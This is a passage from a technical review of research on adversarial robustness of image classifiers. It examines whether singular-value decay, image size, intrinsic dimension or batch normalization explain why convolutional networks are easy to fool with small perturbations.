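with δ now measured at the cut-off k. He added that no essentially sharper bound exists. Truncation can therefore amplify a perturbation when it cuts between two close singular values. Keeping only the larger pattern of the 2×2 image turns the change of 0.014 into a change of 0.75 when g = 0.01, but only 0.028 when g = 0.5 (own calculation).

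The slope is a sensible measure in this setting. If the singular values decay exponentially with slope −β and the perturbation is much smaller than the gap, each of the two ratios in the bracket is about 1/(e^β − 1). The bracket then comes to about 30 for a slope of −0.072 and about 14 for a slope of −0.17 (own calculation). Unlike the bound on angles alone, this bound also accounts for how much the patterns contribute to the image. Ong and colleagues propose an algorithm that merges closely spaced singular values before rebuilding an image, and their concern about spacing is justified for that algorithm. But they use it to detect attacks, and the networks whose failures they set out to explain have no such step.

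For an ordinary network, the argument would need a separate reason why the local Lipschitz constant should be larger at images whose singular values decay slowly. One possibility is that such images contain more fine detail and that training makes networks especially sensitive to it. Steep decay and stability would then go together in photographs because of what the network had learned. Widening the gaps between an image's singular values would help only if it also moved the image to a region where the network's gradients were smaller.

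## Are datasets with steeper decay harder to attack?

Images with steeply decaying singular values could be harder to attack even though a network never computes their singular vectors. Ong and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of four datasets, in which networks were generally more robust on the datasets with steeper decay. But image size predicts the robustness ranking slightly better, and enlarging the images makes ordinary networks easier to fool even when the slope of the decay stays the same.

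### The comparison of 2018

Ong and colleagues measured the slopes of 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they used the development set of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, which they considered similar in difficulty to ImageNet. The last column of the table multiplies each slope by the image's side length in pixels (own calculation).

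| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Clean accuracy | Slope, mean ± standard deviation | Slope × side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 | 99.3% | −0.4 ± 0.5 | −11 |
| SVHN | 32×32, colour | 10 | 95.1% | −0.38 ± 0.12 | −12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 | 85.8% | −0.17 ± 0.04 | −5 |
| ImageNet | 299×299, colour | 1,000 | 74.8% | −0.072 ± 0.019 | −22 |

Ong and colleagues then attacked a small all-convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and Inception v3, a much larger network, on ImageNet. They measured clean accuracy on ImageNet with its 50,000 validation pictures. Besides DeepFool, they used attacks that follow the gradient in one step (FGM) or several (BIM), and the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks, which search for a small successful change by optimisation. They also used a universal perturbation that works on many images, a printed-looking patch,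 and stAdv, which bends the image slightly. They measured the strength of an attack as the ℓ2 length of the change divided by that of the image, and recorded how accuracy fell as the strength rose. MNIST was the most robust, followed by SVHN, with CIFAR-10 close behind, and ImageNet was the least. They concluded that datasets with steeper slopes are more robust.

The slopes fit this ranking only loosely. MNIST was clearly more robust than SVHN, although their slopes are almost the same. SVHN and CIFAR-10 were almost equally robust, although SVHN's slope is more than twice as steep. The MNIST slope is also doubtful. MNIST digits fit into a 20×20 box inside the 28×28 frame, so the 21st to 25th singular values of every image are zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the slope depends on how the fit treats these values. This may partly explain why the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

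The measure of attack strength also makes MNIST look more robust. MNIST images are mostly black and so have a small ℓ2 norm, which means that the same relative strength allows a typical change per pixel about 1.6 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST (own calculation). The datasets also rank in the same order by robustness as by clean accuracy, so some of the difference in accuracy under attack may already exist without an attack, whatever the spectra of the images.

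Ong and colleagues take stAdv as further support because it needed much higher strengths than the other attacks. They attribute this to its smooth deformations, which don't make the image rougher. But moving a sharp edge by one pixel changes the brightness of every pixel along it by nearly the full range, so even a barely visible deformation counts as strong under an ℓ2 measure.

### The slope depends on the size of the image

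The slope is a rate per position in the list of singular values, and the lists differ in length, which strongly affects the comparison. Pure noise at 28×28 has a slope of roughly −0.1, steeper than the average ImageNet photograph's −0.072, so by this measure the noise counts as smoother than the photograph.

Multiplying each slope by the image's side length gives the decay over the whole list of singular values, provided that the decay stays exponential. ImageNet, the least robust dataset, then has the steepest slope of the four, at −22, and CIFAR-10 has the shallowest, at −5. But this correction assumes that the singular values of an ImageNet photograph fall by a factor of about two billion from first to last, and rounding the brightness to 256 levels adds enough noise to prevent that. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that ImageNet photographs are the smoothest, though it does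 show that the ranking by slope depends on a choice of scale that the theory doesn't determine.

The slope per position does have the advantage of not changing when an image is enlarged by replacing every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. The enlargement multiplies all the original singular values by b and adds only zeros, so the slope over the original positions stays the same, while the slope multiplied by the side becomes b times steeper. Enlarging images this way is therefore a good test of Ong and colleagues' explanation, because it changes the number of pixels without changing the picture or its slope per position.

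### Enlarged images are easier to attack at the same slope

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, ran this test on CIFAR-10. They had a reason to expect that larger images would be more vulnerable. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d pixel values. Before training, programmers usually draw the weights at random with a typical size of 1/√d, so that the score varies by about the same amount however many inputs there are. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The d contributions all add up, and the score moves by about

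d · ε · (1/√d) = ε√d

Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by only about ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of architecture. The proof doesn't cover trained weights or residual networks such as ResNet-50.

To see what happens after training, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The gradients still grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times larger at 256 pixels than at 32, and the networks became more vulnerable, though their clean accuracy stayed the same. The slopes of the images hadn't changed, so the slope can't account for the increase in vulnerability.

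The √d rule also fits the 2018 ranking by Ong and colleagues, and more closely than the order by slope does. The values of √d are 28 for MNIST, 55 for both SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 518 for the ImageNet pictures (own calculation), which puts MNIST first, the two 32-pixel datasets together in the middle and ImageNet far behind. The rule also suits their measure of attack strength, because both they and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the permitted ℓ2 length grow with the image. With only four datasets, though, a good fit isn't strong evidence for either explanation.

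Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, enlarged MNIST digits in the same way and also found that ordinarily trained networks became far easier to fool. They then proved that this vulnerability comes from the training, not the images. A classifier for the enlarged images can average each b×b block and pass the result to a classifier for the original size. Averaging shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of b, so fooling this classifier takes a change at least b times longer than fooling the original one. The enlarged image is also b times longer, so the best achievable robustness relative to the image's length is the same at every size.

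Ordinary training doesn't find such a classifier, but adversarial training seems to come close. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with it, the perturbations needed were twice as long for 56-pixel digits as for the originals, and twice as long again for 112-pixel digits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size of the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. For adversarially trained networks, then, copying pixels may change neither the slope nor the relative robustness. If so, the test isn't evidence against a link between the two in those networks, but the 2018 comparison was of ordinarily trained ones.

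Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copied pixels lack, so these results might not carry over to them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore also shrank 256-pixel ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes. Vulnerability again grew with image size in much the same way. However, PGD training achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail helped.

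Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the shrinking experiment on a larger scale. They prepared photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, and trained 192 networks, each on one size only. They used four architectures, each in four versions, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and two with different kinds of input cleaning. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. This threshold generally fell as the images became larger. For an undefended seed classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, it fell by a factor of ten between 64 and 400 pixels, so the typical change per pixel was about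 three times smaller. Some of that drop may come from CLIP rescaling every picture to 224×224 before processing it.

Shrinking a photograph removes fine detail and can change its singular value slope, so this study doesn't separate size from slope as cleanly as copying pixels does. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

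### More complex images at the same size

Image size can't be the whole explanation, because datasets with images of the same size also differ in robustness. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 with CIFAR-10. The two have almost the same number of pixel values per image (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each. CIFAR-10 was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Enlarging the digits hadn't changed their slope, so MNIST still had the steeper decay and was also more robust. This is better evidence for Ong and colleagues' claim than their own ranking, because it removes the differences in image size and number of classes.

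Shafahi and colleagues give a different explanation, which concerns how widely the images of a class spread out in pixel space. They proved a theorem about any classifier that assigns at most half of the space of possible images to a given class. In the corrected form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, a random image from that class is either already misclassified or open to an adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε with a probability of at least

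1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over all possible images. The reason is that in a space of many dimensions, most points of any region that fills no more than half of it lie close to its border. If a class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for more than 99 percent of its images, however many pixels they had (own calculation). Shafahi and colleagues read a small U as high complexity. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, so they infer that its classes are more spread out and that even the best classifier would be easier to fool.

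The theorem gives no usable number for photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated each class's volume by drawing a box around its images, aligned with the class's principal directions. For the seed photographs, this volume was about e^(−0.8n) at 32 pixels per side and e^(−2.9n) at 96, where n is the number of pixel values. U is then so large that the guaranteed probability is below zero. The classes also become more concentrated as the images get larger, which should leave more room for a robust classifier, but the networks became easier to fool. The estimates are rough because the team had to add rotated, cropped and filtered copies of its images to have enough points for the calculation.

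U describes how a collection of images spreads out, not how the singular values of each image decay. Strong correlation between neighbouring pixels tends to make a class more concentrated and the singular values of its images decay faster, so comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 can't show whether concentration or decay matters for robustness.

MNIST's robustness may also have a simpler explanation, which is that most of its pixels are already black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80 percent of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, and only 6 percent are between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most small changes, and this step alone made an ordinary network about as robust to ℓ∞ attacks as an adversarially trained one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) also concludes that ℓ∞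 robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on other datasets. This explanation applies less well to ℓ2 attacks, which can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and change them from black to white. Shafahi and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm in their comparison, and Ong and colleagues used both kinds of attack.

### Intrinsic dimension and label sharpness

Another measure of a dataset's complexity is its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. If points fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, the number within a distance r of a given point grows as r^m. An image's local intrinsic dimensionality is the exponent m that fits the points closest to it, and it can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

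Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. An attacker can take the k-th most similar training image, which may have a different label, and move the input straight towards it until it becomes the nearest. They proved that with enough data and smoothly distributed images, it is sufficient to cover slightly more than the fraction

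1 − (2k)^(−2/m)

of the distance, as long as this is less than half. For the tenth neighbour, the fraction is 45 percent at m = 10 but only 6 percent at m = 100 (own calculations). *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) adds that as m rises, the required amount not only shrinks but also varies less around its average.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) estimates that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 17, for which the formula gives a change of roughly 30 percent of the distance to the tenth neighbour. A change that large would be visible, so the theorem doesn't explain the tiny perturbations that fool convolutional networks. For these networks, the relationship may even be reversed, with a lower intrinsic dimension increasing vulnerability. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic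 Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports that networks become more vulnerable as the gap between the number of pixels and the intrinsic dimension widens, and at a fixed image size a lower intrinsic dimension means a wider gap.

Konz and Mazurowski also tested whether a property of the data predicts vulnerability once the other differences between datasets are gone. They used the same four datasets as Ong and colleagues, with the full ImageNet collection, and added seven sets of medical scans. They resized all the images to 224×224, reduced every task to two classes and trained six convolutional networks on 500 to 1,750 images from each dataset. The property was label sharpness, the largest value of

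|y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

over pairs of images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂ of 0 or 1. It is high when two very similar images have different labels. This is common in medicine, where a small tumour can be the only difference between a healthy scan and a diseased one.

Across all eleven datasets, a one-step ℓ∞ attack tended to raise the network's loss more where the labels were sharper, with a correlation between 0.18 and 0.77 depending on the network and the strength of the attack. Among the four natural datasets alone, the correlation was negative in every case, between −0.24 and −0.66. The overall correlation therefore comes largely from the difference between medical and natural images, which also differ in many other ways. Loss is also an imperfect measure of damage, since it can rise a lot on images that the network misclassifies anyway.

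Label sharpness doesn't measure singular value decay, so these results neither confirm nor refute the claim about slopes. But they do show that four datasets can establish little. Even with image size and number of classes held equal, label sharpness is associated with vulnerability across eleven datasets but with robustness across the four that Ong and colleagues chose.

### Within ImageNet, weak texture goes with vulnerability

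Comparing images within one dataset avoids most of these problems, because the network, image size and classes are the same. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, found two visible features that make an image easy to attack, a small object and weak texture with low contrast. Weakly textured images tend to be smooth, so Ong and colleagues' theory would instead suggest that they are hard to attack.

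Their measure, object texture intensity, adds up the brightness differences between nearby pixels inside the main object and divides the total by the size of the image. They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by object texture intensity and attacked the lowest 10%. They computed the perturbations on one network and applied them to eight others, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255. The success rate was about 13 percentage points higher than for randomly chosen images, and about 12 points higher when the target networks were adversarially trained. Texture intensity over the whole image was also a better guide to vulnerable images than chance, but not as good as object texture intensity.

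Liang and colleagues suggest that a network has less information for classifying an image with weak texture, so the image has a smaller margin, meaning it lies closer to the boundary with another class. If so, a smooth image could be easy to attack even where the network's scores change slowly.

The result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the network misclassifies the attacked image, even if it would have misclassified the original. Images with small, faint objects are harder to classify even without an attack, so ordinary mistakes probably account for some of the 13 points. Second, texture intensity differs from the singular value slope. Halving all the brightness values in an image halves its texture intensity but leaves its slope unchanged, and a fixed ℓ∞ limit is then twice as large relative to the image. Low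 contrast could therefore explain the vulnerability even if the decay of the singular values has no effect.

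## Does a given network respond more stably to smoother images?

An image can be easy to attack because its margin is small or because the network's scores change quickly around it. Ong and colleagues' idea concerns the second cause. They suggest that the same network should respond more stably to an image whose singular values decay steeply. The existing theorems give no reason to expect this for changes added to the pixels. For attacks that bend the image, they give better bounds when the image is smooth, but only because bending a smooth image changes its pixels less.

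### The image decides only which units are active

Apart from ReLU, a layer of a convolutional network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, so layer k acts as a fixed matrix Mₖ plus a constant. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, write out the chain rule for such a network with L layers. The gradients of all its scores at an image x form the matrix

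J(x) = M_L · D_{L−1}(x) · M_{L−1} · … · D₁(x) · M₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. It has a one for every unit whose input is positive at x, which ReLU lets through, and a zero for every unit that ReLU switches off. Max-pooling adds a selection of the same kind, because it passes on one number from each block. Without ReLU and pooling, the matrices D disappear and the gradient is the same at every image.

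All images that activate the same units share one gradient and form a region in which the network is exactly linear. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains that, for a single score, the local Lipschitz constant within a region is the length of that gradient. The decay of an image's singular values can therefore affect the local constant only by helping to determine which units are active. Durgule's small clothing classifier has 37,632 units (own calculation).

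The four-pixel images from the beginning show that this influence can go either way. Let c be the sum of the two diagonal pixels minus the sum of the other two. The low-contrast image, which has the steep decay, has c = 0.4, and the high-contrast image has c = 1.6. A unit that computes ReLU(c − 1) is off at the low-contrast image and on at the high-contrast one, so its gradient has length 0 at the first and 2 at the second. For a unit that computes ReLU(1 − c), the gradient has length 2 at the first and 0 at the second. Which of these units a network contains depends on its weights, so the image alone does not determine the direction of the influence.

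In a network without added constants (biases), doubling the brightness of an image doubles the input of every unit and switches none of them on or off, so the gradient stays the same. The slope of the singular values also stays the same, but the margin doubles. The brighter image therefore tolerates a perturbation twice as large, at least if the perturbation stays within the region.

The chain rule can fail only when the input to a ReLU is exactly zero, where ReLU has no defined slope. Sbihi and colleagues give the example of x − 1, written as max(x − 1, 0) − max(1 − x, 0). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 1 the chain rule can return anything from 0 to 2, depending on the slope the software assigns to each unit at zero. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a condition on the weights that prevents this error, and nearly all choices of weights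 satisfy it.

### Adding a perturbation and bending the image

Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, proved stability theorems for a broad class of convolutional networks. They consider the part of a network that turns an image f into features Φ(f), before any classifier uses them. Each layer convolves its input with a set of filters, applies a function such as ReLU and pools the results. Φ(f) collects filtered outputs from every layer. For each layer, they require

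max(B, B·L²·R²) ≤ 1

where B limits how much the filters together can increase the squared length of a signal, and L and R are the Lipschitz constants of the activation function and the pooling. Under this condition, adding any perturbation η to any image f changes the features by at most the length of the perturbation:

‖Φ(f + η) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ ‖η‖

The right-hand side doesn't contain f, so blurring the image first wouldn't improve the bound. The network may still respond more stably to some images than to others, because the actual change can be smaller than the bound. But any extra stability at smooth images would have to come from the particular filters.

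Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues (2016), in *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction*, proved the same result for sampled signals. They also calculated a constant for each layer by multiplying the constants of its filters, activation functions and pooling steps. This constant doesn't depend on the image either. With fixed wavelet filters and a separate classifier on top, their best network misclassified only 0.5 percent of MNIST digits, but they didn't test it against adversarial attacks.

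Dividing the filters by a large enough number always satisfies the condition, but ordinary training doesn't do this. The division also shrinks the features and therefore the margins. Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between keeping sensitivity low and preserving the signal's energy.

The image does matter for deformations. A deformation moves the brightness at each point by a small displacement τ, so that f(x) becomes f(x − τ(x)). If f contains no frequencies above R, and τ varies slowly enough from point to point, Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound is

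‖Φ(deformed f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ C · R · ‖τ‖ · ‖f‖

where ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement and C is the same for all networks in the class. An image with half the bandwidth gets a bound half as large. For photographs this is of little use, since a sharp edge contains arbitrarily high frequencies.

Grohs, Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions*, therefore replaced the limit on frequencies with a model of images that have edges. A cartoon function is smooth except for a jump along the curved border of some region. The number K limits how steep the smooth parts can be, how long the border is and how bright the part inside it can be. For these images,

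‖Φ(deformed f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ C_K · ‖τ‖^(1/2)

and for images without edges the exponent rises from ½ to 1. Making a deformation 100 times smaller thus lowers the bound by a factor of 100 for smooth images but only by a factor of 10 for images with edges. The exponent ½ is the best possible. In one dimension, shifting a bar of height 1 by a distance s changes the brightness on two strips of width s, so the change has length √(2s). *Deep convolutional neural networks based on the special affine Fourier transform* (2026) extends the stability result for cartoon functions to networks built on a more general transform.

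The proof has two steps. By the first theorem, the features can't change more than the pixels do. The second step bounds the change in the pixels. Only this step uses the smoothness of the image, and it doesn't involve the network. Grohs and colleagues point out that the same bounds hold for the identity mapping, which returns the image unaltered. The additive and deformation bounds differ because the length of an added perturbation η is fixed in advance, whereas a displacement of one pixel can change the brightness a little or a lot, depending on the picture.

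The smoothness in these bounds is also spatial and can't be determined from the singular values. For example, a 28×28 image whose rows are all the same has rank one, whether each row is a gradual ramp from black to white, a sharp edge between a black half and a white half, or alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide. The edge and the stripes also have the same nonzero singular value, 19.8. But shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes the ramp image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, the edge by 5.3 and the stripes by 28 (own calculations). These theorems are therefore relevant to attacks that deform images smoothly, such as stAdv, but even for those attacks they don't connect stability to singular value decay.

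### Random convolutional networks are fragile at almost any image

The non-expansive networks of Wiatowski and Bölcskei have an upper limit on their sensitivity. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result in the opposite direction for networks with random weights. Their network has several convolutional layers and a final layer that produces a single score, whose sign gives the predicted class. They fix an image whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, then draw all the weights from the usual Gaussian distributions. With at least 95 percent probability, one gradient step of bounded length flips the sign of the score. The bound on the step's length depends on the depth and the activation function but not on the number of pixels.

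The image itself gets longer as pixels are added. If most of its N entries aren't close to zero, its length is proportional to √N, so the perturbation needed is at most a constant times

‖f‖ / √N

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, 1/√N is about 1.8 percent, and for a 299×299 colour photograph it is about 0.2 percent (own calculations). The unknown constant multiplies both figures, so they show how the distance shrinks as images get larger, not its actual value. Even a random linear classifier requires a change of this order, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a substantially smaller one.

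Daniely and Mehalel's argument combines three facts that hold with high probability. The score at the image is at most some constant a. The gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so moving against the initial gradient lowers the score at a rate of at least 2C/3. Over that distance the score falls by at least 4a/3, which takes it below zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already found large gradients at the start of training, but without a bound like the third fact, a large gradient at one point doesn't prove that the label changes nearby.

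The theorem depends on the image only through the size of its entries. The image's singular values, edges and frequencies do not affect the guarantee, which applies equally to a blurred photograph and the sharp original. A mostly black image, such as an MNIST digit, is a partial exception because its Euclidean norm is small for its number of pixels, so the same step is a larger fraction of that norm.

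It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. The proof needs a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The proof also requires a constant number of layers and limits how much the number of channels can increase from one layer to the next, whereas Durgule's network goes from 1 to 32 to 64 channels. The number of input channels must exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of pixel positions, and three colour channels may not be enough. Most importantly, the theorem is about random weights, and training changes the weights. Training could make the gradient systematically shorter at smooth images than at rough ones, but the theorem can't show whether it does.

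### Batch normalization can amplify a tiny change in rank

The closest theoretical result to Ong and colleagues' claim is in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026), which directly connects the rank of the input to adversarial vulnerability. Its theorem concerns batch normalization, a step that many convolutional networks apply after each layer. During training, batch normalization rescales each feature according to how large its values are across a batch of images, which usually makes deep networks easier to train.

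In the theorem, the input is a matrix X with one row for each image in the batch and one column for each feature. Normalization divides every column by its length, and a layer first multiplies X by a weight matrix W:

X → BN(XW)

Soleymani and colleagues leave out ReLU and use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect the rows but preserve their lengths, so any amplification must come from the normalization.

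A batch of two images with two features shows how this works. Suppose the second feature is 0 for the first image and 0.01 for the second, while the first feature is 1 and 0. Normalization stretches the second column to length 1:

(1, 0), (0, 0.01) → (1, 0), (0, 1)

Now let the second feature be 0.01 for the first image and 0 for the second. The columns become parallel, and normalization gives

(1, 0.01), (0, 0) → (1, 1), (0, 0)

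where each bracket is one image. The two inputs are 0.014 apart and the two outputs 1.41, so one step has amplified the difference by a factor of 100. The first batch has rank 2 and the second has rank 1. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes the factor as large as one likes (own calculations). Practical versions of batch normalization add a small constant to the squared length before dividing, which puts a ceiling on the factor for each layer.

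The theorem extends this effect over many layers. For every depth m, there are orthogonal weights for which the network's Lipschitz constant is at least C·e^(γm), with positive constants C and γ. The proof follows a pair of inputs, called witnesses, through the network:

1. The first input, X₀, has columns of length 1 that are almost parallel. Its largest singular value is close to √k, where k is the number of columns, and all the others are √ε, with ε exponentially small in the depth.
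2. The second input, Y₀, is X₀ with its smallest singular value set to zero. It is √ε away from X₀ and has rank k − 1.
3. At each layer, some rotation makes the singular values of the first input more equal after normalization, by at least a fixed factor, until they are nearly equal. Soleymani and colleagues choose such a rotation every time. After m layers, the smallest singular value is above a constant that doesn't depend on the depth.
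4. No layer can raise the rank, so the second input still has rank k − 1 or less at the end. A matrix of lower rank is always at least as far from X as the smallest singular value of X, so the outputs are a constant distance apart.

Dividing that constant distance by √ε gives the exponential growth. With a suitable linear classifier at the end, the low-rank input has a constant margin, yet an exponentially small change to it flips its label. Appendices extend the theorem to normalization that also subtracts the mean, and to ReLU. The ReLU extension adds 2 to every normalized value, which makes them all positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

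The guaranteed growth is modest at realistic depths. For two features, the constants in the proof give guaranteed growth of less than 7 percent per layer, or a factor of about 26 over 56 layers (own calculation). The true constant can be far larger, as the two-image example shows.

Ong and colleagues would expect a steep drop in the singular values to make an input stable. In this theorem, however, the fragile input has the steep drop, with one large singular value followed by tiny ones and at least one zero. Soleymani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which batch-normalized networks with linear activations avoid exploding gradients if the batch is far enough from losing rank. The two papers agree that the perturbation adds weight to the tail of the spectrum, but they disagree about which inputs are vulnerable to it.

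Soleymani and colleagues checked the growth numerically with two features, choosing each layer's rotation by grid search. The ratio of output distance to input distance grew exponentially with depth for the witness pair and for randomly rotated copies of it. For generic pairs, which differed by random Gaussian perturbations, the median and 95th percentile of this ratio stayed nearly flat. The exponential growth is therefore a worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. However, the experiment doesn't show that a trained network has weights like the constructed ones, or that real inputs lie near the witnesses.

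### Four kinds of noise on CIFAR-10

To test the idea on a trained network, Soleymani and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images and classified them with a pretrained ResNet56, a 56-layer convolutional network with batch normalization. They compared four kinds of noise:

- Pixel noise changes every pixel independently.
- Row noise adds one random number to each whole row.
- Column noise does the same for columns.
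- Singular-value noise changes only the singular values of the image and keeps its patterns uⱼvⱼᵀ.

All four kinds of noise had the same total energy before the pixels were clipped to the valid range. Singular-value noise reduced accuracy, confidence and margin much less than the other three did. The same held for small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In one example, singular-value noise made a 5 look more like an 8 to a human, but the network still classified it correctly, while barely visible pixel noise caused it to misclassify the digit.

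Soleymani and colleagues conclude that noise does more damage when it introduces new singular directions, but their rank measurements only partly support this. Pixel noise strongly increased the images' effective rank, a measure of how many patterns have substantial weight. Row and column noise barely increased it and sometimes lowered it, which isn't surprising because each adds only one rank-one pattern. Yet both did much more damage than singular-value noise. An increase in rank therefore can't fully explain the damage, although row and column noise do change the image's patterns.

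On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate under weak noise but then failed more abruptly than networks without it. This is better evidence that normalization itself matters, because the network design and the noise are otherwise the same, but it doesn't show that the rank of the image explains the difference.

### A batch of images is not an image

The theorem and the experiments concern different matrices, which is the main gap between them. The theorem's X holds a whole batch, with one image per row, whereas the experiments measure and change the rank of a single image's pixel matrix. After mean subtraction, the batch's squared singular values are proportional to the variances along its principal directions. They are therefore a small-sample estimate of the dataset's spectrum, which the singular values of individual images don't determine.

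The distinction is a little less sharp in a convolutional layer, because batch normalization usually pools its statistics over all positions as well as all images. The rows of X then correspond to patches, and Soleymani and colleagues mention patch-based representations. A smooth image has similar patches, which could bring X closer to low rank. But X would still mix patches from the whole batch, and it would not be the pixel matrix whose singular values they altered. If the argument did apply here, it would imply that smooth images are more fragile.

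Another difficulty is that, after training, networks normally stop computing the size of each feature from the current batch and use averages stored during training instead. Batch normalization then multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another, which can be merged into the weights of the preceding layer. The new image can no longer change the factor by which the network scales its features, so the mechanism in the proof disappears and the chain rule applies as before. The factors may still be large, since a feature that typically varied by 0.01 during training is multiplied by about 100, but they are the same for every image, smooth or rough. Soleymani and colleagues describe their noise and measurements in detail in an appendix, but do not say whether the networks used batch statistics or stored ones.

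The noise was also random, and random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, as the generic pairs in the simulation illustrate. But it can reveal something about the gradient, because when small noise is spread evenly over a set of directions, the expected squared change in a score depends on the average squared gradient along those directions. Singular-value noise on one 32×32 colour channel can use only 32 of 1,024 directions, but it puts correspondingly more energy into each. If the gradient were spread evenly over all directions, singular-value noise and pixel noise would have the same expected effect (own calculation). The weaker effect of singular-value noise suggests that the network is less sensitive than average along the image's own patterns. One possible reason, unrelated to normalization, is that multiplying all the singular values by the same factor changes only the image's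 brightness. This rarely changes what the image shows, so the network may learn to ignore it during training.

The four kinds of noise also differ in frequency. Pixel noise contains all frequencies equally. Row noise is constant along each row but varies randomly between rows, so it includes the highest vertical frequencies, and column noise includes the highest horizontal ones. Singular-value noise consists of the image's own patterns, and in photographs those with large singular values are mostly smooth. Unlike the other kinds, it also leaves the black border around MNIST digits untouched. A network that is especially sensitive to high frequencies could produce the same ranking without responding to rank. Soleymani and colleagues could have separated these explanations by comparing smooth noise that introduces new singular directions with rough noise of equal energy that doesn't.

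## How does the spectrum of the training data shape the function that training finds?

Training sets a network's weights from a whole collection of images, so the relevant spectrum is the dataset spectrum, the variances of the images along their principal directions. Theorists have proved that a steep dataset spectrum can make a classifier either harder or much easier to attack, under different assumptions about where the classifier's weights lie.

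One dataset can also have a steeper spectrum than another even though the singular values of its individual images decay more slowly. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 90 percent of the variance lies in 86 of 784 directions (11 percent) for MNIST and in 98 of 3,072 (3 percent) for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 therefore has the steeper dataset spectrum relative to image size, but the slopes that Ong and colleagues measured show that the singular values of individual images decay faster in MNIST.

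### Variance along the direction a classifier reads

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of a weighted sum w·x. Its gradient is w everywhere, so an image x lies at a distance of |w·x|/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes. An attacker who may add any perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can flip the label of every image closer to the boundary than ε. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out how many images this is. If the images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the score w·x has standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), and the share of images within reach is

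2Φ(ε‖w‖ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

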